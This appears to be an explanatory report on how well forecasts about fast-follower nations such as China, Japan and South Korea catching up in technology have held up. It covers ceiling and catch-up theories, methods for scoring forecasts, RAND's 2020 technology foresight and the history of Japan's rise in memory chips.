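# How well have forecasts about fast-follower nations catching up in technology held up?

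## What do experts mean when they say a country can only imitate?

A fast follower is a country or firm that enters a technology after others have shown it works, then catches up quickly. Economists and policy analysts have long disagreed about what happens once a follower nears the frontier, the best performance anyone has reached in that technology at a given date. Some expect it to stall there, because copying and inventing require different abilities, while others expect it to overtake the leaders. In recent years the argument has mostly been about China.

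A well-known forecast of stalling is *Why China Can't Innovate*, published in the *Harvard Business Review* in March 2014 by Abrami, Kirby and McFarlan, a political economist, a historian and a management scholar. They opened by contrasting China's past inventions, from gunpowder and the compass to paper money, with a common picture of modern China as a land of rote learners where breakthroughs are rare. They thought Chinese people had plenty of talent but were limited by the political system around their schools, universities and firms. In a line that reappears in Brookings' *The Ties that Bind*, they complained that the governance of state universities leaves "too many decisions to too few, too self-important, people."

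So the title is broader than the article's forecast, which is that Chinese engineers will fall short where the Communist Party has tight control and would do better if it loosened that control. *Can China Lead?*, a book by the same three authors published that year, includes the same condition. According to David Hurst's *China's Strategic Challenge* in strategy+business, the book argues that the growth miracle will end unless the Party builds the institutions of a modern state. The book also acknowledges that established Chinese firms are good at adapting technology and rich enough to buy what they lack.

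Others made similar claims. In November 2013, the technology academic Vivek Wadhwa published *Chinese Can Innovate–But China Can't*. That month the management writers Gupta and Wang, in *China Can't be A Global Innovation Leader*, listed hurdles from schooling to state firms. In May 2014 Joe Biden, then US vice president, challenged a class of Air Force cadets to name one innovative product from China.

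### Inventing, making and leading a market

"Can't innovate" may mean that a country cannot invent, that it cannot make the most advanced products, or that it cannot lead a world market. Writers switch between these meanings, even though evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

Wadhwa's claim was about invention. He accepted that Chinese companies had perfected incremental improvement and ran supply chains superbly, and denied only that they produced the ground-breaking work that creates new industries. A decade earlier, Steinfeld's *China's Shallow Integration* (2004) had made a claim about production, that Chinese firms were stuck in commodity manufacturing and competed by cutting costs. Market leadership is distinct from both. Motorola invented the mobile phone and lost the market to Nokia. Shin (2015) describes how Samsung took the flash memory market from Toshiba, although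 Toshiba's development capability seemed to remain about as good as Samsung's, so it is hard to say whether technological leadership moved at all.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as innovation. The economist Richard Freeman, in his *Introduction to The Source of Innovation in China* (2015), includes any new or improved product or process, such as the adaptation of foreign technology to Chinese conditions that made Alibaba a success. Wadhwa calls much the same adaptation copying. *In Tech, China Marches Forward* (2018), a rebuttal in the Yale student magazine China Hands, cites the messaging app WeChat, which added payments before Facebook did. The example is a fair answer to people who deny that Chinese firms have ideas, but a poor one to people who deny that they can lead abroad, since the magazine concedes that WeChat had struggled in foreign markets.

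The forecasts take three forms. A ceiling forecast holds that a country will copy or assemble but not lead. Wadhwa made one when he wrote that China would never fulfil its potential as an innovator while the government remained involved. A lag forecast puts the follower a stated number of months or years behind. A takeover forecast has the follower passing the leader, usually by a stated date. Gupta and Wang asked senior executives at some of China's largest state-owned companies for forecasts of this third kind. Over half thought China would be a bigger economic power than the United States in 2025, but only 13% thought it would have overtaken the United States at the technology frontier by then. Freeman expected Chinese scientists and firms to become leaders in global innovation "eventually", which is a takeover forecast without a date. One product launch can settle a lag forecast, but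 an undated forecast is hard to prove wrong because the forecaster can always ask for more time.

### Why there might be a ceiling

The reasons people give for a ceiling predict rather different things.

The first explanation is schooling. Exams that reward known answers select and train people who are quick to give them. Firms and laboratories then hire those people, and the few who prefer unusual questions leave or stop asking them. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former head of Google China whom Gupta and Wang quote, said that Chinese education makes people hardworking and strong in fundamentals but does not make them original. Gupta and Wang also point to culture, arguing that Silicon Valley thrives on a mixture of backgrounds that China lacks. Some Chinese people agreed. In 2013 an anonymous essay on the question site Zhihu, translated as ChinaFile's *Why Do Chinese Lack Creativity?*,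 drew hundreds of comments. If schooling were the limit, it should hold back every industry about equally and take a generation to overcome.

This looks like the weakest of the arguments, and Wadhwa, otherwise a firm sceptic, rejects it. His research team traced 12% of start-ups in Silicon Valley to Chinese immigrant founders, and found that Chinese immigrants contributed to 17% of the global patents credited to the United States. He also found his students at Tsinghua University no different from those he taught at Stanford. Emigrants are a selected group, so the figures don't rule out a problem with the schools, but they are hard to reconcile with a fixed cultural barrier to innovation. Freeman adds that the person who builds a new industry comes from the top of the distribution of talent, so a country with a lower average can still produce the winner if enough people try. But if talent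 follows a bell curve and a million people try, quadrupling their number raises the expected best by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. Scale can therefore offset somewhat worse schools, but not much worse ones, unless exceptional people are more common than a bell curve implies.

The argument from political freedom, which Abrami and her co-authors chose, is stronger. New ideas tend to look unpromising at first. In an open system someone will fund one anyway, but a single refusal can end it where one hierarchy controls appointments and money. Their book points out that a university's Party representative outranks its president. The Brookings commentary, written from first-hand experience of Chinese engineering societies, puts Party members at 30 to 40% of their boards and describes one of them ending a rambling discussion by saying the Party would not be interested. The writer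 admits that the idea was impractical. Western societies tolerate such talk because it occasionally produces something useful.

These are impressions rather than measurements, but the mechanism is plausible. It implies a limit on innovation that lasts as long as the political system does, except where the Party badly wants a technology and the same hierarchy helps to develop it. A reviewer of the book noticed this exception at the time. *Can China Lead in Innovation?* (2014) called the book's conclusion surprising and said China could well take the lead in complex systems that need very large investments, provided they raised no national security problem.

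Weak patent protection helps a country while it is behind, because firms can copy freely and know-how spreads. It starts to hurt near the frontier, where there is less left to copy and rivals can take what a firm has paid to develop. The political scientist Andrew Kennedy makes this argument in *Slouching Tiger, Roaring Dragon*, and Gupta and Wang make it too. If they are right, a country should catch up quickly and then slow down, so fast catching up does not by itself disprove the idea of a ceiling.

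Gupta and Wang's figures are consistent with a limit on China's ability to innovate, but also with a country that had only just started innovating. In 2012 China accounted for 13.7% of the world's research and development spending, yet inventors based there received only 1.8% of the patents granted by the US office and 1.2% of those granted by the European office. Inventors in Japan received 20.0% and 19.6%. Foreign patents come later than the spending that leads to them, however, and by Kennedy's figures China's spending had risen from about $30 billion in 2000 to $183 billion in 2011. A firm that sells mostly at home also has little reason to file abroad.

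State ownership is another obstacle. Gupta and Wang describe companies whose first duty is employment, and which have no pressure to take risks because they get privileged access to inputs and face little competition. They also cite two deans, at Tsinghua and Peking Universities, who wrote in *Science* that cultivating powerful officials did more for a grant application than good research. Kennedy explains why state direction might do more harm at the frontier than during catch-up. A government that is catching up can see which technologies work, because the leader has already built them. At the frontier nobody can see that, and officials are more likely to back the wrong firms, or simply the ones they know. He notes that the state in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan stepped back as some of their high-technology industries matured. He also found that China was moving away from basic and applied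 research, which fell from 22% of its total research effort in 2000 to 16% in 2012, when Japan and South Korea typically spent 30 to 40% of theirs on it. On this view, private firms under competition should break through while state champions stall. Gupta and Wang named the telecoms equipment makers Huawei and ZTE as exceptions.

The remaining argument is about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing and cannot read from a blueprint or a patent. Gilli and Gilli (2019) make the most careful case of the group in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, which applies the argument to weapons. They hold that copying beats inventing only if the copier has, or can easily get, the laboratories, tools and trained people to use a foreign design, and if the know-how behind that design can be transferred.

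They argue that both conditions were easy to meet around 1900 and that complexity has since made both harder to meet. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 used 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 used 5.6 million. Every added part can clash with the others. Engineers find the clashes by testing, and what they learn stays in their heads and in the habits of their teams, where a thief cannot get it. The John Walker spy ring gave the Soviet Union information about how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines could not cut metal accurately enough to use it. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, Mauro Gilli used jet engines as his contemporary example. China had worked on them since the 1980s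 and spent more than $20 billion in the previous decade, but its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests.

This argument may not extend far beyond fighters and submarines. Gilli and Gilli argue that skill in civilian industry no longer carries over to weapons, so their conclusion can hardly be applied directly to phones or solar panels. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), a columnist found the case strong for the most advanced defence systems but doubted that it had much to offer on simpler technologies. Followers may also lower the barrier by doing their own research, which Hou and co-authors (2016), writing about China's innovation policy, argue makes foreign tacit knowledge easier to absorb. Nor do the Gillis call imitation impossible. Andrea Gilli told Gady that some countries might catch up with time and effort, so the argument is more a forecast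 of a delay of unspecified length than of a permanent limit. It implies slow progress in products with many closely fitted parts and long testing, and much quicker progress where a factory can buy standard machines and start production.

### Why a follower might catch up, or pass

The opposing tradition starts with the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who studied nineteenth-century Europe and argued in 1962 that backwardness has advantages. A follower saves the cost of research that others have done and avoids their mistakes and dead ends. It can then spend the savings on improving the product, perhaps beyond the original.

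A follower that only borrows technology does not become the new leader. Suppose the frontier advances by an amount *g* each year, and the follower closes a fixed share *c* of the remaining distance *d*. The distance then changes by *g* − *cd* a year and settles where *d* = *g*/*c*. Since the leader covers *g* in a year, the follower ends up 1/*c* years behind, however fast the leader is moving. If it closes a quarter of the gap each year, it stays four years behind. To overtake the leader, the follower has to improve on what it copied, or something has to disrupt the leader.

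Carlota Perez and Luc Soete argued in 1988 that poorer countries can most easily enter a technology at the first or last of its four phases, an idea that *Technological change and opportunities for development as a moving target* (Pérez, 2001) restates. In the last phase, maturity, the work is routine and cheap labour is an advantage, but profits are thin and there is little left to improve. In the middle phases, the leaders' accumulated experience shuts newcomers out. The first phase is open to followers if the technology belongs to a new technological revolution, because much of the knowledge is still in universities where anyone can study it, investment costs are fairly low, and experience with the old technology may even be a handicap. Followers still need skilled people, infrastructure and demanding customers, which they may have built up during years of routine work on mature products.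 On this account, we should expect followers to overtake leaders when a new technology replaces an old one, and very rarely while a technology is just ageing.

The economist Keun Lee adopted their phrase for these openings, "windows of opportunity", and broadened it. In *Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership*, Lee and Malerba (2017) describe a latecomer that enters on low costs, gradually gains market share, forges ahead when a window opens, and eventually loses its lead to a newer entrant. A window can open through a change in technology, as when Korean electronics firms passed Japanese ones in the switch from analogue to digital, through a surge of new buyers or a slump that makes entry cheap, or through a change in government policy. The latecomer must also be able to use the window, and the incumbent must respond badly, typically because its current success keeps it focused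 on the old product. Lee and Malerba object to the older product-cycle theory, in which production moves to poorer countries as goods mature, because it implicitly assumes, like the ceiling forecast, that leadership stays in the rich ones.

Their account explains catch-up better than it predicts it, because almost any outcome fits one of its patterns. Besides the standard cycle, it allows for followers that stall (Irish software is their example), leaders that persist, old and new leaders that coexist, and old leaders that return. Landini, Lee and Malerba (2017) made it more precise with a simulation in which the outcome depended on factors such as how disruptive the new technology was and how locked-in the incumbents were. A forecaster would still have to identify the window of opportunity and estimate those factors in advance.

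Britons once accused the United States and Germany of copying. Samuel Slater helped found the American cotton industry with English machine designs he had memorized before emigrating, and Parliament passed the Merchandise Marks Act of 1887 partly to stop German goods from passing as British. Both countries went on to lead. Gilli and Gilli accept this history and add that Japan, which had mostly sailed British-built warships a few years earlier, had by 1912–13 commissioned two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts. But they argue that those followers had much simpler machines to copy. Japan had some of the world's best high-technology industries and decades of American collaboration behind it when it built its F-2 fighter at the end of the twentieth century, yet the aircraft was no better than the F-16 it was based on and cost at least twice as much.

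## How can a forecast of catching up be scored?

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of U.S. AI publications will have a Chinese co-author* (2020) is a good example of a well-made forecasting question. RAND, an American research institute that works largely for the government, asked about one number for one year, 2021. Between October 2020 and April 2021, 106 people made 149 forecasts, and RAND settled the question in January 2022. Hardly any predictions that China would or wouldn't catch up were this specific, so anyone scoring them has to reconstruct some of what they meant.

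A forecast can be scored only if it is stated in a way that could turn out false. Wadhwa's claim that China would never fulfil its potential as an innovator while the government remained involved can't be refuted, because nobody can observe unfulfilled potential. He is more definite in the rest of his article, where he denies that Chinese companies produce the ground-breaking work that creates new industries. A testable version is that, as long as the state stays involved, no Chinese company will create a new industry that firms elsewhere then enter. Wadhwa might object to the rewording, but it specifies what would count against him. It also excludes some bad evidence, since a Chinese firm could sell half the world's phones without refuting it.

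The claim also needs a date. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, using a dictionary to interpret vague wording. "Soon" meant one to five years and "long term" meant 11 to 25. Statements with "will" or "likely" counted as forecasts but those with "may" did not, and "in the future" was too vague to use. The dictionary is less help with ceiling forecasts, which predict that something will never happen, because Mullins analysed no forecasts of that kind.

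This report gives forecasts of "never" and "eventually" the same deadline, ten years from publication. Without a deadline, a forecast of "never" could be proved wrong but not right, and the reverse is true of "eventually". Giving unlimited time to only one of them would favour it. Ten years is arbitrary, but five would be hard on takeover forecasts, and twenty would leave most forecasts written since 2006 ungraded.

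Ideally, the grader picks the measure before seeing the outcome. Someone grading a 2013 forecast in 2026 can't do that, because they already know roughly what happened to solar panels and batteries. They may unintentionally pick the measure that makes a forecaster they dislike look foolish. The best substitute is to take the measure from the forecaster's own words and, where those words fit two measures, to give the verdict under each.

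### The grades

- Held: the event came by its date, or the predicted limit or lag lasted to the end of its horizon. A "never" that has survived ten years and is still true in December 2026 counts as held.
- Held for a time: a predicted limit or lag lasted for at least half its horizon and then gave way. A "never" that breaks down in its eighth year belongs here, as does one that breaks down in its fifteenth.
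- Failed: the event did not come by its date, or the limit or lag gave way in the first half of its horizon.
- Untestable: the claim names nothing observable, the data do not exist, a condition in the forecast never came about, or the horizon is still running and nothing has refuted the claim yet.

This report scores dates using the margin Mullins used, which allows an error of 30% of the forecast's length in either direction. An event forecast in 1990 for 2000 could therefore come between 1997 and 2003. If the forecast said "by" some year, there is no limit on how early the event may come. A forecast that a follower is four years behind holds if the follower takes between 2.8 and 5.2 years to reach the leader's present level. If a forecaster gave a range, the outcome must fall within it. Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time with a 30% margin and 33% of the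 time with a 50% margin, so the width of the margin matters a good deal.

A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition is met. Abrami and her co-authors thought Chinese engineers would do better if the Party loosened its control. The Party has not loosened it, so the only part of their claim that can be scored is that engineers will fall short where control is tight.

### The measure can decide the verdict

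Whether a forecast of catching up held can depend on the measure used. Suppose someone had forecast in the 1990s that South Korea would lead in flash memory, the market that Samsung took from Toshiba. The forecast held by share of sales, because Samsung has been the largest seller for most of the time since the early 2000s. It is doubtful by best performance, given Shin's view that Toshiba remained about as good at development. It failed by original invention, since a Toshiba engineer invented flash memory in the 1980s. The result by profit changes with the year, and Samsung's chip division made a heavy loss in 2023 while the company was still the largest maker of memory chips. The forecast also failed on independence from foreign inputs, because Korean plants rely on Dutch, American and Japanese machines and materials.

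Where a forecaster said only that a country would "lead", the default measure is best performance, with market share reported beside it.

Inputs such as research spending are a poor substitute for either. *China's Propensity for Innovation in the 21st Century* (Popper, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a country's innovation potential, meaning assets such as research budgets, doctorates and patents, from its system's ability to turn them into results. Two countries with the same assets may therefore get very different results. The RAND team described two futures some 30 years away. In one, China has closed most gaps and excels in some sectors; in the other, it has replaced the United States as the global leader. The team declined to say which was more likely, which was reasonable in 2020 but means the scenarios can't be scored as a forecast.

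### Scoring probabilities and lags

When a forecaster gives a probability, a plain grade discards information. The usual alternative is the Brier score, introduced at the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). In its common modern form, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst. A 10% forecast for an event that then happens scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens. Brier's original version added the squared errors for every possible outcome, such as rain and no rain, so its scores for a yes-or-no event are twice as large, and the worst is 2.

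Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not expect to improve by misstating their beliefs. Suppose the real chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster states *f*. The expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which rearranges to (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when *f* equals *p*. Someone who correctly believes the chance is 30% but says zero to sound decisive should expect a score of 0.30, which is worse than the 0.21 they could expect from saying 30%.

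A forecast's score is most informative when compared with a baseline. Brier gave an example of ten rain forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19 on his scale, where lower is better, while forecasting a 30% chance every time would have scored 0.42. A baseline for overtaking in technology is much harder to establish, because it depends on which countries and industries are counted as contenders.

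Lag forecasts can be scored more simply by their error in years, which is the real lag minus the forecast lag. If an analyst says that China is five years behind on some product and a Chinese firm matches it after two, the error is −3 years, and the minus sign means the follower caught up sooner than forecast. Mullins uses the same convention for dates, and also averages the errors with their signs removed, because otherwise a forecaster who was three years early as often as three years late would average zero error.

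Most forecasts about catching up can be graded but not given a probability score, because they don't state probabilities. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found the same problem in older long-range forecasts, along with loose wording and missing data. The World Meteorological Organization's guidance for weather forecasts, *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, similarly recommends checking worded forecasts by yes or no or by category, and using probability scores only for forecasts that state probabilities.

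There are exceptions. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored judgements made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation. But even a numerical score reveals little about a single forecast. If an event happens after someone gave it a 10% chance, the forecaster may have judged badly, or this may be the one time in ten that such an event should happen.

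### A worked example: RAND's forecast for 2020

*The Global Technology Revolution 2020, In-Depth Analyses* (2006) rates 29 countries on the same list of technologies for a stated year, which makes its forecast unusually easy to check. Silberglitt, Anton and colleagues wrote it for the National Intelligence Council, the long-range analysis centre of the US intelligence agencies, as part of a project in which, according to Defense One's *What US Intelligence Thought 2020 Would Look Like* (2020), analysts consulted hundreds of experts across five continents.

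The RAND team listed 56 applications that might exist by 2020 and kept 16 that seemed likely to be widely available, in demand and useful in several sectors. They sorted the 16 by how much scientific capability each required, and the countries by how much they expected each to have. Under this scheme, a country could acquire every application at or below its own level. The standard for acquiring a technology was easy to meet, because a country could develop it, obtain it through a transfer or collaboration, or buy it.

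The team separately assessed each country's ability to put technologies into wide use. They judged which of ten factors, including financing, infrastructure and education, would help the country (drivers) and which would hinder it (barriers). A factor could be both. They multiplied the share of applications the country could acquire by the share of factors that were drivers, and plotted the result against the share that were barriers. China could acquire 12 of 16 applications and had seven drivers and seven barriers, so it scored 12/16 × 7/10 = 52.5%, plotted against 70%.

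| Country | Applications (of 16) | Drivers (of 10) | Barriers (of 10) | Applications × drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 | 10 | 4 | 100% |
| South Korea | 16 | 9 | 3 | 90% |
| Japan | 16 | 9 | 3 | 90% |
| China | 12 | 7 | 7 | 52.5% |
| India | 12 | 6 | 7 | 45% |
| Poland | 12 | 5 | 6 | 37.5% |
| Russia | 12 | 4 | 7 | 30% |
| Brazil | 9 | 4 | 7 | 22.5% |
| Iran | 5 | 2 | 7 | 6% |

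The four applications missing from China's list were devices for getting information anywhere, sensors throughout public places, wearable computers and tissue engineering. Three of these exclusions were wrong. By 2020 most Chinese adults had a smartphone, China had more surveillance cameras than any other country, and Xiaomi and Huawei were among the world's largest sellers of wearable devices. The exclusion of tissue engineering can't be tested, because the technology had barely reached ordinary medicine anywhere.

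RAND expected China to be able to acquire 12 of the applications, and most of those forecasts held up. In some cases China went well beyond acquiring the technology. In 2017, it opened a quantum-encrypted communications line between Beijing and Shanghai. The forecast for cheap self-sufficient housing can't be tested because such housing never became a mass product, and RAND itself rated it technically unlikely by 2020. RAND expected South Korea to be able to acquire all the applications, which looks right. Its forecast that Russia would slip as a technological power also sounds right, but RAND gave no clear measure for it.

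The forecast of a near-tie between China and India has not held up well. *The Global Innovation Sweepstakes* (Manning and Engelke, 2018) discusses China and the United States as a pair and puts the next group under the heading "Other Top-Tier Contenders". But it assesses innovation, which is a harder test than acquiring technology.

A ceiling forecast can fail because the follower improves or because the technology gets easier. RAND's error seems to have been more about the technologies than about China. It forecast information access for only seven of the 29 countries, but smartphones became cheap enough to spread through most of the other 22. Five years after the study, its lead author, Richard Silberglitt, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Tech Is Invented Globally but Adopted One Country at a Time* that three applications were moving faster than anticipated. Two of them, information access and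 pervasive sensors, were among the four that RAND had expected China to lack.

### Which forecasts people remember

The RAND study called its results "foresights (not predictions or forecasts)", but it described what countries "will" be able to do, so it counts as a forecast under Mullins's dictionary. The headline of RAND's 2006 press release, *Advanced Countries Will Benefit Most from Progress in Technology*, left out the caveat. The title *Why China Can't Innovate* similarly left out the conditions of an argument about political control. Claims tend to lose their conditions as people repeat them, so the repeated version is often bolder and easier to refute than the original.

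People also remember the wrong forecasts. Quartz recalls a technologist's 1995 dismissal of the web in *Newsweek*, which writers still quote as an example of overconfidence. Nobody quotes a sceptic who was right about some forgotten product. This bias is severe for ceiling forecasts, because a correct one leaves no event to write about.

Forecasters and their employers tend to err the other way. In 1964 RAND asked 82 experts about the future, and RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) says many of their predictions came true, including artificial organs. Mullins graded 61 forecasts from the same study and counted 11, or about 18%, as correct. Both accounts can be right, because a prediction that came true decades late counts as a success in a retrospective article but as a failure under a 30% margin. The same applies to predictions of things that already existed, such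 as the experts' forecast that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, when the bazooka dates from 1942.

In the same Open Philanthropy essay, Muehlhauser notes that writers list prescient forecasts or failed ones depending on whether they think long-range forecasting works. Holden Karnofsky tried to avoid this in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022) by choosing Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their fiction, and having researchers grade their non-fiction predictions. Asimov got about half right and Heinlein about 35%, and Karnofsky thought the overall record respectable. *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* discusses a reply by the blogger Dan Luu, who examined futurists' predictions in detail and judged their record bad.

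Some of that disagreement is about how hard the predictions were, which a hit rate doesn't measure. The Chinese international relations scholar Yan Xuetong graded his own 2013 book about China's rise in an essay that The East is Read translated as *Yan Xuetong*. He counted 243.5 correct predictions out of 296, or 82.3%. He also conceded that national pride had led him to overestimate China's growth, and that correct predictions add little when they match what most people already expect. Graders also use different standards. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, rated the accuracy of 1990s forecasts for 2020 as "quite high", partly on experts' judgement, whereas only 37% of the technology forecasts in Mullins's collection passed.

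The following sections cover forecasts that have a date and a named author or organisation, and that concern a country's position in semiconductors, telecoms, solar power, batteries or AI models. The criteria for inclusion are the same whether a forecast proved right or wrong, and whether it predicted that a country would take over an industry or only get so far. Official targets are treated separately because they are partly wishes. Where a forecast's original wording survives, it is used instead of later quotations. The sample is not random. It leans towards writing in English and claims striking enough to be repeated, so it probably contains too many failures. The overall failure rate is therefore weak evidence of how often experts are wrong, but comparisons between different kinds of forecast about the same industry are somewhat safer.

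## Were the advances of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in chips foreseen?

Semiconductors have the longest record of forecasts to check. Japan took the market for memory chips from the United States in the early 1980s, South Korea took it from Japan in the 1990s, and Taiwan now manufactures most of the world's most advanced processors.

### The reputation for cheap copies

The best-known American dismissal of post-war Japan came from John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 214th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1954) records that Dulles, who had just been to Tokyo, told the Council he had warned the Japanese premier, Shigeru Yoshida, not to expect a big American market because "the Japanese don't make the things we want." The Council's executive secretary wrote the summary the next day, so the exact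 words may be his rather than Dulles's. Two months later, according to the U.S. State Department's *United States Summary Minutes of Meeting*, Dulles showed Yoshida a brightly patterned flannel shirt made in Japan from cheap material, an exact copy of a better American cloth. He thought Southeast Asia was a more likely market for Japanese goods.

Dulles was predicting what Americans would buy, not claiming that Japan could only copy. In the same November conversation, he urged Yoshida to recover the will of a great nation and spoke of what an industrious people could accomplish. His prediction soon proved wrong, as American imports from Japan more than tripled between 1954 and 1959 and by then included millions of transistor radios. His remark is not graded in the table below because he was talking about shirts.

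### How Japan won the memory market

A DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) chip holds the data a computer is working on. Each generation stores four times as much as the one before (1K, or about a thousand bits, then 4K, 16K, 64K and so on), and a new one arrived roughly every three years in this period. Intel's 1K chip created the market and by 1972 was the best-selling integrated circuit in the world. During the 1970s, American firms outsold Japanese ones by two to one in semiconductors overall and by more than three to one in integrated circuits (Langlois and Steinmueller 1999, *Strategy and Circumstance*).

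In 1975, a forecast that Japanese chipmakers would stay behind the Americans would have looked reasonable, because a follower that aims at the leader's current product always arrives late. In his history of the memory industry, Shin describes how Japanese firms closed in on the 1K chip only to find the Americans selling 4K, and then nearly mastered 4K as the Americans moved to 16K.

From 1976 to 1980, the Japanese government and five Japanese electronics companies ran the VLSI project (for "very-large-scale integration", meaning many more transistors on each chip). The companies changed their target and began to work on two generations of chips at once, 16K and 64K. They had a 64K chip in 1979, at nearly the same time as the Americans.

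Historians disagree about how much the project contributed. American congressional reports and trade journals of the early 1980s stressed its importance. Shin cites later researchers who found that the companies had cooperated only on electron-beam equipment, and that 15 to 20% of the budget went to joint laboratories. *半導体の歴史*, a Japanese history of semiconductors, gives more credit to two separate laboratories, one belonging to Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi and the other to NEC and Toshiba. These laboratories turned the research into practical 64K and 256K chips, and continued without subsidy after 1980. Shin thinks the project gave everyone a common direction. This disagreement matters for later forecasts because people who credited Japan's success to a national plan had reason to fear the next one.

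By 1980 the Japanese chips were also more reliable than American ones, and cheaper. Hewlett-Packard, a large American customer, compared 16K chips from three American and three Japanese manufacturers that year. Shin, quoting a 1997 book, reports that chips from the best American firm had six times as many errors as those from the worst Japanese firm. Langlois and Steinmueller put Japanese defect rates at between a half and a tenth of American rates.

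The highest share that each country's firms reached in successive generations shows how fast the market moved:

| Generation | Introduced | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 1970 | 95% | 5% |
| 4K | about 1973 | 83% | 17% |
| 16K | 1976 | 59% | 41% |
| 64K | 1979 | 29% | 71% |
| 256K | 1982 | 8% | 92% |
| 1M | 1985 | 4% | 96% |
| 4M | about 1988 | 2% | 98% |

These shares, which Langlois and Steinmueller take from the market research firm Dataquest, cover only chips sold on the open market. They leave out the large numbers of chips that IBM and AT&T made for their own use, so they overstate the decline in American chipmaking ability.

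An observer in the mid-1970s could have seen some of the causes of Japan's advance. Japanese chipmakers were divisions of large electronics groups, which could pay for new factories during a recession. Between 1973 and 1978 they put 17.8% of their sales into capital spending, compared with 12% for American producers. American firms also chose radical new designs for the 64K chip and ran into production trouble, while the Japanese scaled up a process they already knew.

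Other causes were close to luck. In the early 1970s nearly half the integrated circuits sold in Japan went into desktop calculators. Portable devices need circuits that use little power, so Japanese firms learned to make CMOS circuits, which American firms had mostly passed over because they cost more. By 1983–84 CMOS cost less than the rival type, and much of what American firms had learned about that type was obsolete. Forecasters could hardly have predicted this from the calculator market.

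### Shimura's forecast of a reversal

At least one writer expected Japan to overtake the United States in chips. In June 1980 the Japanese magazine *Chuo Koron* ran a 24-page article by the technology writer Yukio Shimura about a semiconductor war between the two countries. Its first chapter was titled "A Hypothesis: The Day When Silicon Valley Collapses". Shimura recalls in *The "US/Japan Reversal" Prediction came true* that American firms then had over half of world shipments and Japanese firms under 40%, and that American reporters sought him out because his view seemed radical. His evidence was the gap in quality between American and Japanese chips and the sale of Silicon Valley firms such as Fairchild to outside owners.

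His account gives no target date, so the ten-year rule sets the deadline at June 1990. Japanese firms passed American ones in world chip sales in about 1986, so the forecast of a reversal came true about four years before the deadline. The collapse of Silicon Valley did not happen. According to Langlois and Steinmueller, more new semiconductor firms started up in the mid-1980s than in any earlier period.

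Some caution is needed because Shimura was judging his own forecast years later and had called the collapse a hypothesis. The forecast was also less bold than American reporters thought, since Japanese producers already had 42% of the market for 16K memory by the middle of 1979. But he published a view that turned out to be right about the market, for reasons that readers could check at the time.

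### Japan and the computer industry

After the price collapse and recession of 1985, every American firm that sold memory on the open market left the business except Texas Instruments and Micron. Many American writers expected the country to lose its computer industry next. They reasoned that the loss of chips would bring down every industry that used them, which Langlois and Steinmueller, in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry*, compare to the Cold War domino theory. They cite Charles Ferguson's 1985 writing and a 1993 book by Tom Forester as extreme cases. Ferguson had largely recanted by 1993, and they write that most of Forester's predictions were already false when his book came out.

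The fear had been partly about another Japanese plan, the Fifth Generation project, which the Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched in 1982. This ten-year programme aimed to build computers that could reason, hold a conversation and translate. They would use many processors in parallel and run logic programs, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the machine works out what follows. In 1983 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in their book *The Fifth Generation* that Japan could take the lead in computing unless the United States responded.

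The project spent roughly $400 million and produced working parallel machines, but almost nobody bought them, partly because ordinary workstations were improving so fast. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone. The project failed to meet its official target, and computers were still far from being able to converse or translate.

The American warning is untestable under the rules for conditional forecasts, because it described what would happen if the United States did nothing, and the United States acted. The Pentagon began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, and American computer firms set up a joint research company at about the same time. Given how little came of the Japanese project, though, it seems unlikely that the American response saved the industry.

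In 1989 the MIT Commission on Industrial Productivity, which studied why American manufacturing was losing ground, judged the country's independent chipmakers "too fragmented" to meet better-organised Japanese competition, and called for consolidation. It gave no date, but its judgement implied that a fragmented industry would go on losing. This proved wrong by about 1993, when American firms regained the larger share of world chip sales even though the industry was, if anything, fragmenting further.

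The most specific prediction of the period, that the United States would lose its lead in computers around 1994, survives second-hand. Miller (1992), in *Studies of Japanese Technology*, described seeing it in a graph on the wall at Sematech, the consortium that American chipmakers and the Pentagon had founded in 1987 to improve manufacturing. Miller, who had served on panels that assessed Japanese technology, took it as another sign of American decline, along with the loss of a consumer electronics industry that he thought Japan had already annihilated. He did not say how the graph measured the lead.

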